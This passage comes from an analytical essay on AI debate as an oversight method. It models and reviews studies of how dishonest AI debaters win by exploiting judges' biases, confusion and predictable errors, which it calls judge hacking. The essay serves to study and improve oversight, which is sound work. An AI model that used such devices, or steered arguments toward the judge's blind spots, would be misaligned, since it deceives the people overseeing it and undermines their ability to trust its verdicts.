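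Learning can also make a receiver more vulnerable. Chen and Lin give an example in which a sender does much better against a receiver who learns from past rounds than against a perfectly rational one. A judge whose habits change during training may therefore give a persuader new ways to influence them.

### Several advisers with different interests

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends Bayesian persuasion to a user who talks to several AI advisers. Each adviser commits to a rule for conducting conversations, much as a company fixes a model's weights before releasing it. Each adviser's utility depends on what the user ends up doing, not on being declared the winner.

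The main condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, plus a constant, matches the user's payoff to within ε for every action and every state of the world. For example, a doctor might consult AI advisers from several drug companies. Each adviser wants the patient to recover but also gets a bonus when the doctor prescribes its company's drug. If every company has an adviser, the bonuses average out to a constant, and ε is 0. If there are three drugs and one has no adviser, the average is higher for the other two. With a bonus of 0.2, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1, ε is then 0.05.

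In equilibrium, no adviser can gain by switching to the conversation rule that is best for the user. Suppose the user would learn the same thing and act the same way whichever adviser switched. Then the switch can't raise the weighted average of the advisers' payoffs. Since this average is close to the user's own payoff, the switch can't help the user much either. The user's payoff is therefore within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser could provide.

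This guarantee covers every equilibrium, but it requires a user who makes the best use of every adviser. Collina and colleagues prove another version for a user who honestly reports their current estimates during the conversation and then chooses by quantal response. Suppose a fully helpful adviser would let the user estimate the payoff of each of n actions to within e. The user's shortfall from the best possible payoff is then at most

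2ε + 2e + (exp(4λe) − 1) + ln(n)/λ.

The last term is the loss from random mistakes and shrinks as λ rises. The exponential term grows with λ because a more precise user reacts more sharply to small differences between the estimates that different advisers would produce. With two actions, ε = 0 and e = 0.01, the bound is 0.45 at λ = 2, 0.38 at λ = 5 and more than 1 at λ = 20, where it guarantees nothing. Greater precision can therefore weaken this guarantee without necessarily making the user worse off.

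Accurate estimates may also take a very long conversation. Collina and colleagues show that honest exchanges produce accurate estimates if the user's and the advisers' information overlap enough that having one makes the other less valuable. But for e = 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure, their worst-case formula requires about 6 × 10²⁰ rounds, though real conversations might need far fewer. In a third version of the guarantee, the user avoids this problem by testing all the advisers in advance and then working only with the best one. The user again gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser could provide.

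The advisers also have to take each other into account. Collina and colleagues describe a case in which two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor mainly wants convictions and the defence lawyer mainly wants acquittals, but each also prefers correct verdicts. Their payoffs add up to the judge's, so ε is 0. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge is then right two-thirds of the time, no better than by convicting everyone. If the lawyers instead respond to each other, the judge is always right in equilibrium.

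The experiments mainly test whether the condition on payoffs is realistic. Collina and colleagues gave a language model 100 different prompts for rating films and compared the ratings with human averages. The best weighted combination had about 75% less squared error than the best single set of ratings, but the simple average did worse than that set. On 1,000 ethical scenarios, a weighted combination reduced the error by 52%, but this test used the same model with another prompt in place of a human. Combinations of nine language models also matched individual people's survey answers better than any single model did.

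These results are encouraging about average error, but ε is the largest error over all actions and states. The researchers also computed equilibria for small games with up to six advisers and no human participants. The modeled user did at least as well as the theory predicts, and usually better. Adding a second adviser helped significantly in most cases.

Debate fails this condition on payoffs. Each debater's payoff depends on who wins, regardless of who is right, so no weighted average of the two payoffs can follow the truth. If the judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the smallest possible ε is 0.5, and subtracting 2ε leaves a guarantee of zero. Debate therefore has to rely on the honest debater's ability to prove the other wrong, as in Milgrom and Roberts' argument.

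### Claims the judge can't check

The debaters' opposed interests carry over to AI debate because the rules create them. Shared knowledge carries over only partly, because although two copies of the same model usually know the same facts, the copy that constructed an argument may know about a flaw in it that the other hasn't found.

The usual reasons for trusting a speaker with a stake in the outcome are weaker in AI debate. Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* lists five: some messages are easier to send when the facts are favourable, the speaker shares the listener's interests, the listener can verify the message, the speaker has a reputation to protect, or the speaker has committed to a policy. A debater rewarded only for winning doesn't share the judge's interest in the truth. It also has no reputation to protect if the judge decides each debate separately. Fixed weights are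 a kind of commitment, but training keeps changing them, and the judge doesn't know what policy they produce.

Commitment matters less when information is verifiable. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova, 2022) shows that a sender who always wants the receiver to take the same one of two actions can then do as well without commitment as with it, if the set of possible states is rich enough. A debater may therefore be able to manipulate the judge by selecting true facts as effectively as it could with commitment.

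Presenting evidence can also reduce a debater's reward, for example when training penalises length. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, Kartik, Lee and Suen find that when senders incur a penalty for disclosing verifiable information, more disclosure by one sender can lead others to disclose less. Adding a sender can then leave the receiver worse off.

The assumption that speakers can't fake evidence is the hardest to defend. Suppose the litigants in the jury example could invent test results for $5 each, less than the cost of a single real test, and the jury couldn't tell the difference. Both would invent all their evidence and pay the same for it, so the jury would end at 50% whatever the machine's true failure rate. The jury's naivety was harmless in the original example only because the truth made one side's evidence cheaper.

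Refutation could restore that advantage in a debate. Suppose every claim takes the same effort to make, and the judge's chance of siding with a debater equals that debater's share of the claims that survive the opponent's attacks. If the judge rejects 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones, the same calculation as for the jury gives the honest side odds of 0.9 to 0.2, or an 82% chance of winning. If the judge can't follow the refutations and rejects 30% of false claims but 40% of true ones, the honest side's chance falls to 46%.

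## Biases and confusion that debaters can exploit

A judge who can't follow a refutation can still notice which debater wrote more, sounded more expert, or defended the answer that seemed likelier from the start. Impressions like these pull the verdict in a predictable direction, so debaters can learn to create them. The logit formula for noisy verdicts needs only a small extension to cover this. The honest side now wins with probability

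P = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(Δ + b_h − b_d))).

Here b_h is how much the judge's biases add to the apparent strength of the honest side's case, and b_d is how much they add to the dishonest side's. Both are in the same units as the truth edge, Δ. If Δ = 1, b_h = 0, and the liar's jargon makes b_d = 0.6, the judge decides as though the truth edge were 0.4.

Suppose again that each debater chooses to be honest or to lie, and that each has an even chance of winning if both make the same choice. Lying is the dominant strategy when the liar's bias advantage, b_d − b_h, is greater than Δ, and honesty is dominant when it is smaller. The table gives the honest side's chance of winning against a liar when Δ = 1.

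| Liar's bias advantage | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 88% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.4 | 45% | 31% | 12% |

The judge's precision affects how much better one strategy is than the other, but not which one is better. If the lie looks stronger to judges than the truth, making them more attentive increases the incentive to lie.

### Biases that both sides can use

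Both debaters can write at length, use technical terms or sound confident. If they do so equally, b_h and b_d cancel, and the honest side wins as often as before. But debates have a limited length, so padding leaves less room for evidence.

In an invented example, each debater has ten sentences. A sentence of evidence adds 0.3 to the honest side's apparent strength but only 0.2 to the liar's, because the liar's evidence is worse. A sentence of impressive jargon helps both sides equally. With λ = 1, the debaters' best choices are as follows.

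| Value of a sentence of jargon | Honest side writes | Liar writes | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Evidence | Evidence | 73% |
| 0.25 | Evidence | Jargon | 62% |
| 0.35 | Jargon | Jargon | 50% |

In the last row, the bias gives neither side an advantage, but each side wins half the time because the transcript contains no evidence. In the middle row, both debaters could use jargon, but only the liar does, because the liar loses less by leaving out evidence. A device does less damage if its effect wears off. If jargon worth 0.35 stopped working after three sentences, each debater would fill the other seven with evidence, and the honest side would win 67% of the time.

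Neither debater's best choice here depends on what the other does. A debater gains by padding even if its opponent never pads, so an informal agreement not to pad wouldn't last. *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests* (Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya, 2016) similarly finds that in one type of contest where rivals spend resources to persuade an audience, each side's best level of spending doesn't depend on the other's.

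Votes on chatbot answers give some idea of how strong such biases are. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a regression with the same structure as the biased logit judge. Each model has a strength, and differences in style add to or subtract from it. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, eight times that of the most influential kind of formatting. An advantage of one unit on the regression's normalised length scale would turn an even vote into 56% against 44%. Correcting for style moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th.

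Chen, Chiang and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* in April 2025 and got almost the same coefficient for length, 0.238. They also found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but every coefficient for tone was below 0.05 in absolute value after the regression controlled for the model, length and formatting.

Neither analysis isolates bias, because longer answers may be better on average, and voters chose the answer they liked, which isn't always the true one.

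### Biases that belong to the claim

An honest debater can offset the advantage an opponent gains from jargon by using the same jargon. But when the judge already believes the false answer, that bias helps only the dishonest debater, so it doesn't cancel out.

*Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2009) models a court that starts with prior odds and multiplies them by the ratio of the two sides' evidence, which it takes at face value. Suppose a judge initially gives the true answer a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If the honest side's evidence looks three times as strong as the liar's, the odds become 3 to 4, or 43%. If the judge picks each side with probability equal to this final belief, the honest side wins 43% of the time, so lying is the better strategy. If the judge instead always picks the likelier answer, the honest side loses every debate unless its evidence looks more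 than four times as strong as the liar's.

Instructions to the judge can have a similar effect. Suppose the judge may reject the standard answer only if at least 90% sure that it is wrong, and the debaters think the judge is equally likely to hold any prior belief. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, a challenger whose evidence is as strong as the defender's then wins only 10% of the time, and needs evidence nine times as strong for an even chance, whether or not the standard answer is true.

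Some biases of this kind are sensible bets. Recchia and colleagues told 192 participants that GPT-4 had answered most, but not all, of a set of hard questions correctly. Its actual accuracy was 75%. Everyone could question the model before answering, and half of the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but not overall.

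A bias can raise a judge's overall accuracy and still make lying the better strategy on some questions. Suppose the honest side would win 73% of debates before a judge with no prior view. A second judge knows that the model is right 75% of the time and gives its answer prior odds of 3 to 1. Before this judge, the honest side wins 89% of debates when the model's answer is true and 48% when it is false. Trusting the model raises the judge's overall accuracy from 73% to 79%, so a developer who measured only overall accuracy would want to keep this bias, even though it makes lying the better strategy on the quarter of questions where the model is wrong.

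### Tricks that only one side will use

An honest debater may refuse to use some tricks, perhaps because earlier training taught it to argue fairly or because the tricks involve falsehoods, such as misrepresenting the opponent's position. The next table gives the honest side's chance of winning when Δ = 1, λ = 1 and the trick is worth 1.5.

| | Liar argues plainly | Liar uses the trick |
|---|---|---|
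| Honest side argues plainly | 73% | 38% |
| Honest side uses the trick | 92% | 73% |

Against a liar who uses the trick, an honest debater does 35 percentage points worse by not using it too. This restraint also makes lying the better strategy for a debater who would otherwise have to argue plainly.

When debaters are rewarded for winning, the honest side has no reason to avoid the trick. If it is allowed to use the trick, both sides will, and the true answer again wins 73% of the time. Two debaters who both use tricks to argue for the true answer are still in an honest equilibrium, because neither gains by switching to the false answer. But training has also taught them to manipulate people, which developers may dislike even when the verdicts are right. Banning the trick works only if dishonest debaters obey the ban too, since honest debaters who obey it alone do worse than they would with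 no ban.

### Confusing the judge

A debater can also make it harder for the judge to tell which case is stronger, for instance by burying the main point in detail. This lowers λ without requiring any false statements, as the complicated but truthful reports in Jin and colleagues' experiment show.

Suppose the truth edge is 1 and the judge has no biases. At λ = 2, a liar wins 12% of debates. If the liar can reduce λ to 0.5, the win rate rises to 38%, and at λ = 0.1 it is about 48%. It never passes 50%, because a completely confused judge picks either side with equal probability. Confusion alone can't make lying better than honesty, but it can shrink the gain from honesty until a small penalty on honesty outweighs it.

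The debater whose case looks stronger, usually the honest one, benefits when the judge is less confused. But if bias makes the lie look stronger by 1, the honest debater benefits from confusion, winning 45% of debates when the judge is more confused (λ = 0.2) and only 12% when the judge is less confused (λ = 2).

All this assumes that a confused judge has no other basis for a decision. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's court, an exponent on the ratio of evidence controls how sensitive the court is to that ratio, but it doesn't apply to the prior odds. At an exponent of zero, the court decides on its prior belief alone. In the earlier example, the judge gave the true answer a 20% chance and the honest side won 43% of debates. If the liar can confuse this judge completely, the honest side wins only 20%. The liar then wins 80%, well over half, because confusion removes the effect of the evidence but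 leaves the judge's bias in place.

A more attentive judge also helps the honest side more in their model than in the first formula of this section. If the exponent rises from 1 to 2, evidence that looks three times as strong counts as nine times as strong. The odds become 9 to 4, and the honest side wins 69% of the time. In the first formula, greater precision magnifies bias and evidence together, so it could never turn a likely loss for the honest side into a likely win.

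Which formula is more realistic probably depends on the bias. Judges who lose track of the argument still know what they believed beforehand and can see which side wrote more, but they must follow a clever fallacy at least partway to be fooled by it. An experiment could test this by making the same debate harder to read and checking whether the verdicts move towards 50% or towards the judges' initial beliefs.

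If confused judges do fall back on their prior beliefs, debaters should be most confusing when the judge already agrees with them. In *Complicating to Persuade?*, Perez and Prady find a similar pattern in a model where a sender seeks a receiver's approval and chooses how complex to make a report. The sender simplifies when the receiver would otherwise reject the request. If the receiver leans towards approval, complexity makes the receiver less selective, and reports can become needlessly complex.

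A judge who treated complexity as a sign of a weak case would penalise honest debaters too, because some true answers need complicated explanations. Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2023), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex*, find a similar pattern in a model where designers choose both the quality and the complexity of a product. Low-quality products needn't be complex, and products become both better and more complex when the designer's interests are closer to those of the person deciding whether to accept them. The judge can't always rely on the opponent to explain what is wrong with a complex argument either, since some arguments are so obscure that the opponent can't find the flaw.

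### Loaded arguments in detective stories

Liu and colleagues tested several of these biases in a study of 369 people. They chose four short mysteries with known solutions. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had suspected most. The judges relied on six turns of debate instead of the story. Each side presented facts, argued its case, and then rebutted the other side. The debaters could interpret the facts but not invent new ones.

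Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, for a total of 68. In an altered debate, one side's argument and rebuttal used one of four devices:

- **anchoring**, which organised the later turns around facts from the opening;
- **verbosity**, which added words and supporting detail;
- **fallacies**, such as straw men and false dilemmas;
- **jargon**, which made the argument sound legalistic or professional.

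The other side's turns stayed the same. Each person judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for a correct verdict.

Liu and colleagues analysed the verdicts with a regression that has the same form as the biased logit judge:

log-odds that side A wins = α + βX.

X is 1 if side A uses a device, −1 if side B does, and 0 if neither does. The estimate of β is 0.366, so a device multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.44. This corresponds to the average shift of 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. In the formula, β is λ times the bias.

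The estimates for the individual devices were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. Only 72 to 76 people judged each device, so none of the estimates was statistically significant, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The verbosity estimate may also include some legitimate persuasion, because the longer versions contained an extra supporting reason that the opponent's unchanged turns did not answer.

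The raw verdicts fit the formula less neatly than the average suggests:

| | Judges | Chose side A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses a device | 72 | 70.8% |
| Side A uses a device | 148 | 66.9% |
| Side B uses a device | 149 | 49.7% |

Side A should have done better with a device than without one, but it did slightly worse. The shift came from the debates in which side B used a device. The figure for plain debates has a margin of error of about ten points, so the shift may be due to chance. Side A always spoke first, so these devices may instead mainly help the second speaker.

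Speaking order may have had a large effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, the opposite of what would happen if they favoured the last speaker. But the truthful side always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two, so a difference in difficulty between the pairs could also explain the gap. Six AI models that judged the plain debates were right in 5 of 12 verdicts on the first pair and 8 of 12 on the second. This slightly favours a real order effect in people, but four stories are too few to settle the question.

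### Who resisted the devices

In the altered debates, only 30% of judges correctly named the side that had used a device, and only 11% correctly named the type. Those who named the side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so people who had already voted against a debater may have been readier to call that debater biased. The difference therefore does not establish that spotting a device protects people from it.

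These judges were also no better than the others at finding the culprit (52% correct against 51%). The truthful side used the devices about as often as the other side, so marking down debaters who used them helped in some debates and hurt in others.

Developers could fine debaters whenever a judge reports a trick, but false accusations would make the fine less effective. The fine would have to exceed 29% of the prize to offset a gain of 8.6 percentage points with a 30% chance of being caught. But 49% of judges in the plain debates also reported bias. If a debater who used no trick had a 25% chance of being accused, using one would raise the risk by only 5 points, and the fine would have to exceed 1.7 times the prize.

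Liu and colleagues also coded written explanations from 242 judges. The nine who cited an inconsistency in someone's story or testimony all identified the culprit. Eight of them had judged altered debates, and only two of those eight sided with the debater using the device, compared with 119 of the other 188 judges. If all judges were equally susceptible, a result this low would occur about 3% of the time. The researchers compared several kinds of explanation, so one such result by chance would not be very surprising. All nine judges also had the same story, which had the highest accuracy of the four. Its key clue is that a mother says her son left his packed lunch at home, although the lunch is in his school locker. The result justifies testing whether asking judges to look for contradictions helps, but it is too weak to show that it does.

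Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Most of this advantage came from a story in which heel marks in a carpet pointed to the thief. In that story, 85% of judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of those who didn't. But across all the stories, judges who relied on physical evidence sided with the debater using the device 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all judges who explained their verdicts. Paying attention to good evidence and resisting a loaded presentation may be separate skills, just as the truth edge and the bias are separate terms in the formula.

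Choosing judges by confidence or experience wouldn't have helped either. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, and each extra point of confidence on a seven-point scale was associated with 19% higher odds of choosing the side with the device. By contrast, Carro and colleagues found that highly confident verdicts were more accurate in debates about science and technology. Familiarity with the particular bias made no difference in the detective debates.

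### How far the shift changes the incentives

The shift of 8.6 percentage points would be larger in some debates and smaller in others. The logit formula treats the shift in log-odds as constant, so the same device changes the probability of winning most when the debate is close. The table applies the log-odds estimate of 0.366, and the ends of its 95% confidence interval, to an honest debater facing a liar who uses a device.

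| Honest side wins without the device | Small shift (0.13) | Estimated shift (0.37) | Large shift (0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 55% | 49% | 43% |
| 70% | 67% | 62% | 56% |
| 88% | 87% | 84% | 80% |

At the central estimate, the device makes lying the better strategy for a plain-spoken debater whenever honesty would otherwise win less than 59% of the time. Win rates that low are realistic with human judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people were right 57.6% of the time after a debate. In Liu and colleagues' plain debates, they were right in only 37 of 72 cases, so honesty gave almost no advantage even without the device. If the honest side would otherwise have an 88% chance of winning, honesty would remain the better strategy by a wide margin despite this much bias.

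A liar could also combine devices. If the four separate estimates added up, they would total 1.47 log-odds, enough to reduce an honest debater's win rate from 88% to 63% and to make lying the better strategy wherever honesty would otherwise win less than 81% of the time. Nobody has tested the combination, and the effects may well overlap, since a judge already impressed by jargon may not be much more impressed by a long argument.

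The screening with AI judges probably exaggerates the effect of an average loaded argument. Liu and colleagues regenerated each altered debate until the device moved at least one of six models towards the side using it and moved none away. But training also selects arguments that work on the judge, and it can search for them for much longer. The debaters in the study used these devices because they were prompted to, whereas the models that Kenton and colleagues trained against an AI judge learned to exploit the judge without being told to.

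The experiment kept the opponent's turns fixed, so it measures what a debater gains by changing style when the other debater doesn't respond. If the effect is real, two plain debaters are not in equilibrium, because either could gain by adopting a device. This doesn't imply that either would gain by lying, since an honest debater could use the same device or warn the judge about it, and the study allowed neither response.

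A fuller test would let each debater choose between two answers and two styles, which makes four strategies and six pairings of different strategies. Liu and colleagues' design covers three of the six: both sides plain, only the truthful side loaded, and only the false side loaded. The most important missing pairing is a truthful side against a false side when both use loaded language. If the truthful side won clearly less than half of those debates, matching the liar's style wouldn't be enough to make honesty the better strategy.

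## Steering a debate to questions the judge gets wrong

A debater can win without loaded language by moving the argument to a question the judge gets wrong. In the count of primes, the judge was wrong about one number out of 64, and the debate ended on that number.

Suppose debates in some field can end on any of 1,000 small questions, and the judge is wrong about 10 of them. On a test of randomly chosen questions, the judge would score about 99%. Now suppose each debate touches on 50 of these questions, and the liar decides which one the judge must answer. About 40% of debates will include at least one of the 10, and in those debates the liar will choose it and the judge will give the wrong answer. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often the judge decides debates correctly, and Kovařík and Carey propose measuring a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer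 instead.

Debaters can only steer towards errors they can predict. If a tired judge gets 1% of questions wrong and nobody can tell in advance which ones, the liar gains nothing by choosing the question.

### When both sides can steer

The honest debater can also steer the debate. In a simple model, the debaters take turns choosing between two statements, and the dishonest debater chooses last. Each sequence of choices leads to a final question for the judge. The correct answer to every question favors the honest debater, but the judge gets each one wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. Both debaters know which questions the judge will get wrong.

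The way to solve the model is to work backwards. At the last turn the dishonest debater has two endpoints to choose from, and needs the judge to be wrong about only one of them. The chance of this is 1 − (1 − ε)². One turn earlier, the honest debater chooses between two such positions and loses only if both are bad. The dishonest side's chance of winning is then

(1 − (1 − ε)²)².

If ε is 5%, the dishonest debater's choice raises it to 9.75%, and the honest debater's choice lowers that to about 1%. For a longer debate, we apply the formula again to the result. The table gives the dishonest debater's chance of winning.

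| Judge's error at each endpoint | One pair of turns | Two pairs | Three pairs | Five pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.04% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 30% | 26% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 40% | 41% | 42% | 45% | 54% |
| 45% | 49% | 54% | 62% | 87% |

The threshold is the value of ε that the formula leaves unchanged, (3 − √5)/2, or about 38%. As the debate gets longer, the error rate falls toward zero if ε is below this threshold and rises until errors predominate if ε is above it.

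The threshold falls when the debaters have more options. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) gives the threshold for b moves per turn as the solution of (1 − x)^b = x. It is 16.5% with ten moves, 5.6% with fifty and about 3.3% with a hundred. With a hundred moves, a single pair of turns raises a 5% error to 55%. Extra options help both debaters, but help the last to move more. People arguing in ordinary sentences have far more than a hundred options, although many of those amount to the same argument.

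If the honest debater moves last, the threshold with two moves each rises to 62%, and one pair of turns reduces a 5% error to 0.5%. But developers can't arrange this order because they don't know which debater is honest.

### An honest side with only one good reply

The model is generous to the honest side, which always has two good statements to choose from. When an opponent challenges a step in a proof, there may be only one correct justification. If the honest side has a single sound reply at every turn, the liar alone decides where the debate ends. Five choices between two options give the liar 32 possible endpoints, and the chance that the judge is wrong about at least one is

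1 − 0.95³² = 81%.

To keep the liar's chance below 5%, the judge's error rate would have to be under 0.16%. With ten dishonest choices instead of five, it would have to be under 0.005%.

Even one free choice helps the honest debater, but it helps much more at the end of the debate than at the start. If the honest debater can choose between two such trees at the start, the liar's chance falls from 81% to 65%, because both trees probably contain an error somewhere. If the choice comes just before the judge rules, the liar's chance falls to 8%, because the honest debater only has to avoid one bad endpoint and the alternative is usually fine.

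Knowing the subject may give the honest debater several good replies, but they don't help if it can't tell which of them the judge will accept. Suppose the liar knows where the judge errs and can predict the honest debater's replies, but the honest debater doesn't know where the errors are. With five turns each, the liar can again steer to any of 32 endpoints, so it wins 81% of the time. It wins less often if it can't predict the replies.

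### Errors that come in clusters

The model's least realistic assumption is probably that the judge's errors are independent. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* traces systematic human error to causes such as idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Each of these can affect many related questions. For example, a judge who is wrong about how long an expedited passport takes will misjudge most arguments about last-minute travel.

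Suppose the liar opens the debate by choosing one of 20 topics. The judge is wrong about every question in one topic and right about everything else, so the average error is still 5%. The liar chooses the topic the judge gets wrong and wins every time. More turns don't help the honest debater, because the judge is wrong about every question the debate can still reach. If the honest debater chose the topic, it would pick a different one and win every time.

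Clustering can also help the honest side. In the debate where the honest side has only one sound reply per turn, suppose the 32 endpoints form four groups of eight and the judge is either right or wrong about a whole group. The liar's chance of winning is then 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%, instead of 81%. The judge still makes the same number of errors on average, but they fall in fewer debates.

### The same problem in game-playing programs

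Chess programs usually can't search to the end of the game. They look some moves ahead, estimate how good each resulting position is, and assume that each player will choose their best move. This method is called minimax. In a debate, the debaters do the searching and the judge supplies the estimates.

*Properties of Forward Pruning in Game-Tree Search* (Lim and Lee, 2006) recounts that Nau and Beal independently discovered around 1980 that minimax can amplify errors in the estimates. This can make deeper searches less reliable instead of more reliable, an effect researchers call minimax pathology.

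Nau's 1982 paper shows, in a game that Judea Pearl devised, that looking further ahead can lead to worse choices. The board is a grid of random ones and zeros. The players take turns cutting it in half and discarding one half until a single square is left. If that square is a one, the player who moved last wins. Nau calculated how often a program that estimates a position by counting its ones would choose correctly between a winning move and a losing one. With 14 moves left, it was right 60% of the time if it looked one move ahead. Looking 12 moves ahead reduced this to 50%, no better than chance, even though the program's estimates were much more accurate near the end of the game.

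Nau then changed how the board was filled, so that closely related positions had similar strength. In simulations of 3,200 games, the program was right 88% of the time when it looked one move ahead and 98% when it looked 12 moves ahead. Chess and draughts are probably more like this second game. *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* (2004) reports that Beal, and separately Bratko and Gams, also attributed the success of minimax in real games to the similar strength of closely related positions.

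Pearl's own model, from 1984, distinguishes mistaking a win for a loss from mistaking a loss for a win. As in the debate tree, when one side is almost certain to win with perfect play, errors die out if their rate starts below 38% or 62%, depending on who moves last. But in a finely balanced game, where either side might win, Lim and Lee show that both kinds of error grow with the depth of the tree. For example, if the estimates mistake 9.9% of wins for losses and are otherwise correct, that rate rises to 15.2% two moves further from the end.

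Debates may be closer to the balanced case than the simple model suggests, because an honest debater can support a true answer with a bad argument and deserve to lose the exchange that follows. It then has to avoid the exchanges it deserves to lose as well as those the judge gets wrong, which leaves fewer safe paths through the debate.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that minimax tends to make errors worse but that lookahead pathology is uncommon in practice. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes a 2010 analysis in which Nau and colleagues found that pathology is worst when players have many moves, neighbouring positions differ widely in value, and the estimates take only a few distinct values. Debaters have many moves, and a judge who only picks a winner gives an estimate with just two possible values. Whether neighbouring arguments deserve similar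 verdicts depends on the subject. They may not in law, where changing one word of a definition can reverse the answer.

The comparison with chess is also incomplete when the judge makes the same mistake on related questions. A chess program benefits when related positions have similar true values, but repeated mistakes by the judge help a liar who can choose the topic.

### Ordinary questions and debate questions

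A judge's error rate depends on which questions we count. In its post on systematic human errors, UK AISI considers the assumption that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and points out that this bound means little until we say which distribution the questions come from. It could be the natural query distribution, which is how often people normally meet each question, or the induced query distribution, which is how often each question reaches the judge once the debaters have learned to play well.

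Trained debaters might concentrate on strange questions that are very rare in the natural distribution. The judge could be wrong about most of these and still satisfy the bound on ordinary questions.

The bound carries over to debates only if debate doesn't make any question much more common. If no question comes up more than ten times as often in debates as in ordinary life, a natural error rate of 1% can rise to at most 10%. If some questions come up a hundred times as often, the 1% bound guarantees nothing. In the example with 1,000 questions, the ten that the judge got wrong were on average about 40 times as common in debates as in a random sample, so the error rate rose from 1% to 40%.

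Developers can observe the induced distribution by recording which questions trained debaters bring to the judge, though UK AISI notes that the natural distribution may be harder to know. But they can't tell from the questions alone which of the judge's answers are wrong. When a reader asked how to measure ε without an answer key, UK AISI suggested that teams of experts could spend longer on some of the questions to get more accurate answers.

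UK AISI also suggested treating ε, the amount of human error that a protocol should tolerate, as a setting. Developers would raise it until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. This chooses ε based on usefulness rather than safety, and UK AISI admits that the option isn't very attractive.

Developers also have to decide when to test the judge. If they test before training the debaters, they may use questions that the debaters later abandon. If they test after training, they can use the questions that the debaters now raise. But if they then correct the judge's answers and resume training, the debaters have a reason to look for other errors, and the developers would have to test again.

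### Judge hacking in recursive debate

In a recursive debate, such as one about the count of primes, a proposer keeps splitting a claim into smaller ones and a critic chooses which to dispute. Either debater can exploit a judge's systematic errors.

A dishonest critic looks for a true sub-claim that the judge will reject. Suppose an honest argument rests on 1,000 sub-claims and the judge independently has a 0.1% chance of wrongly rejecting each one. There is then a 63% chance that the critic has at least one such sub-claim to attack. A dishonest proposer instead builds a false argument whose only false bottom-level sub-claim is one the judge believes, such as the claim that 57 is prime.

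An honest proposer's best protection is to have other arguments. If it has ten that share no steps, the chance that the judge would wrongly reject at least one step in each is only about 1%. But the proposer has to know which argument the judge will accept, and ten arguments that all depend on the same unpopular fact are no better than one.

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) makes a theoretical case that this problem is serious. As Carro and colleagues summarise the argument, systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, so it is crucial that judging be robust in the worst case over "adversarially reachable claims", the claims to which a debater could steer the argument. Errors that no debater can reach do no harm, but a single reachable error may be enough for a dishonest debater to win, however rare such errors are. Voudouris and colleagues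 propose diverse juries as a partial remedy.

Most experiments make the judge's task easier by not letting debaters seek out questions the judge gets wrong. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern average-case robustness, because they assigned the statements debaters defended. A judge who does well on assigned statements might do much worse if the debater could search through a hundred false statements for the most believable one.

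Theoretical guarantees differ in the same way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* contrasts its own protocol, whose guarantee covers every claim, with an earlier one whose guarantee holds on average, so debaters are honest on all but a small fraction of questions. That fraction could include the questions that matter most. Even the stronger guarantee only ensures that an honest debater can find the flawed sub-claim and show it to the judge, who still has to recognise the flaw.

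UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how developers might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. It leaves systematic human error as an open problem and calls for research into which errors are common and in which subjects. Kenton and colleagues, who trained debaters against an AI judge, expect debate training with current models and protocols to lead to judge hacking by default, unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

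## Debate rules designed for a fallible judge

After watching how people cheat in debates, OpenAI researchers devised several rules in 2019 to restrict debaters. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which one person honestly defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and another defended a worse one. A typical puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts (it stays the same). The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

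Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or answered with questions of their own. Some framed the problem misleadingly and then made statements that were individually true. The honest debater then had to attack that framing, which seemed to persuade judges less than presenting a separate case.

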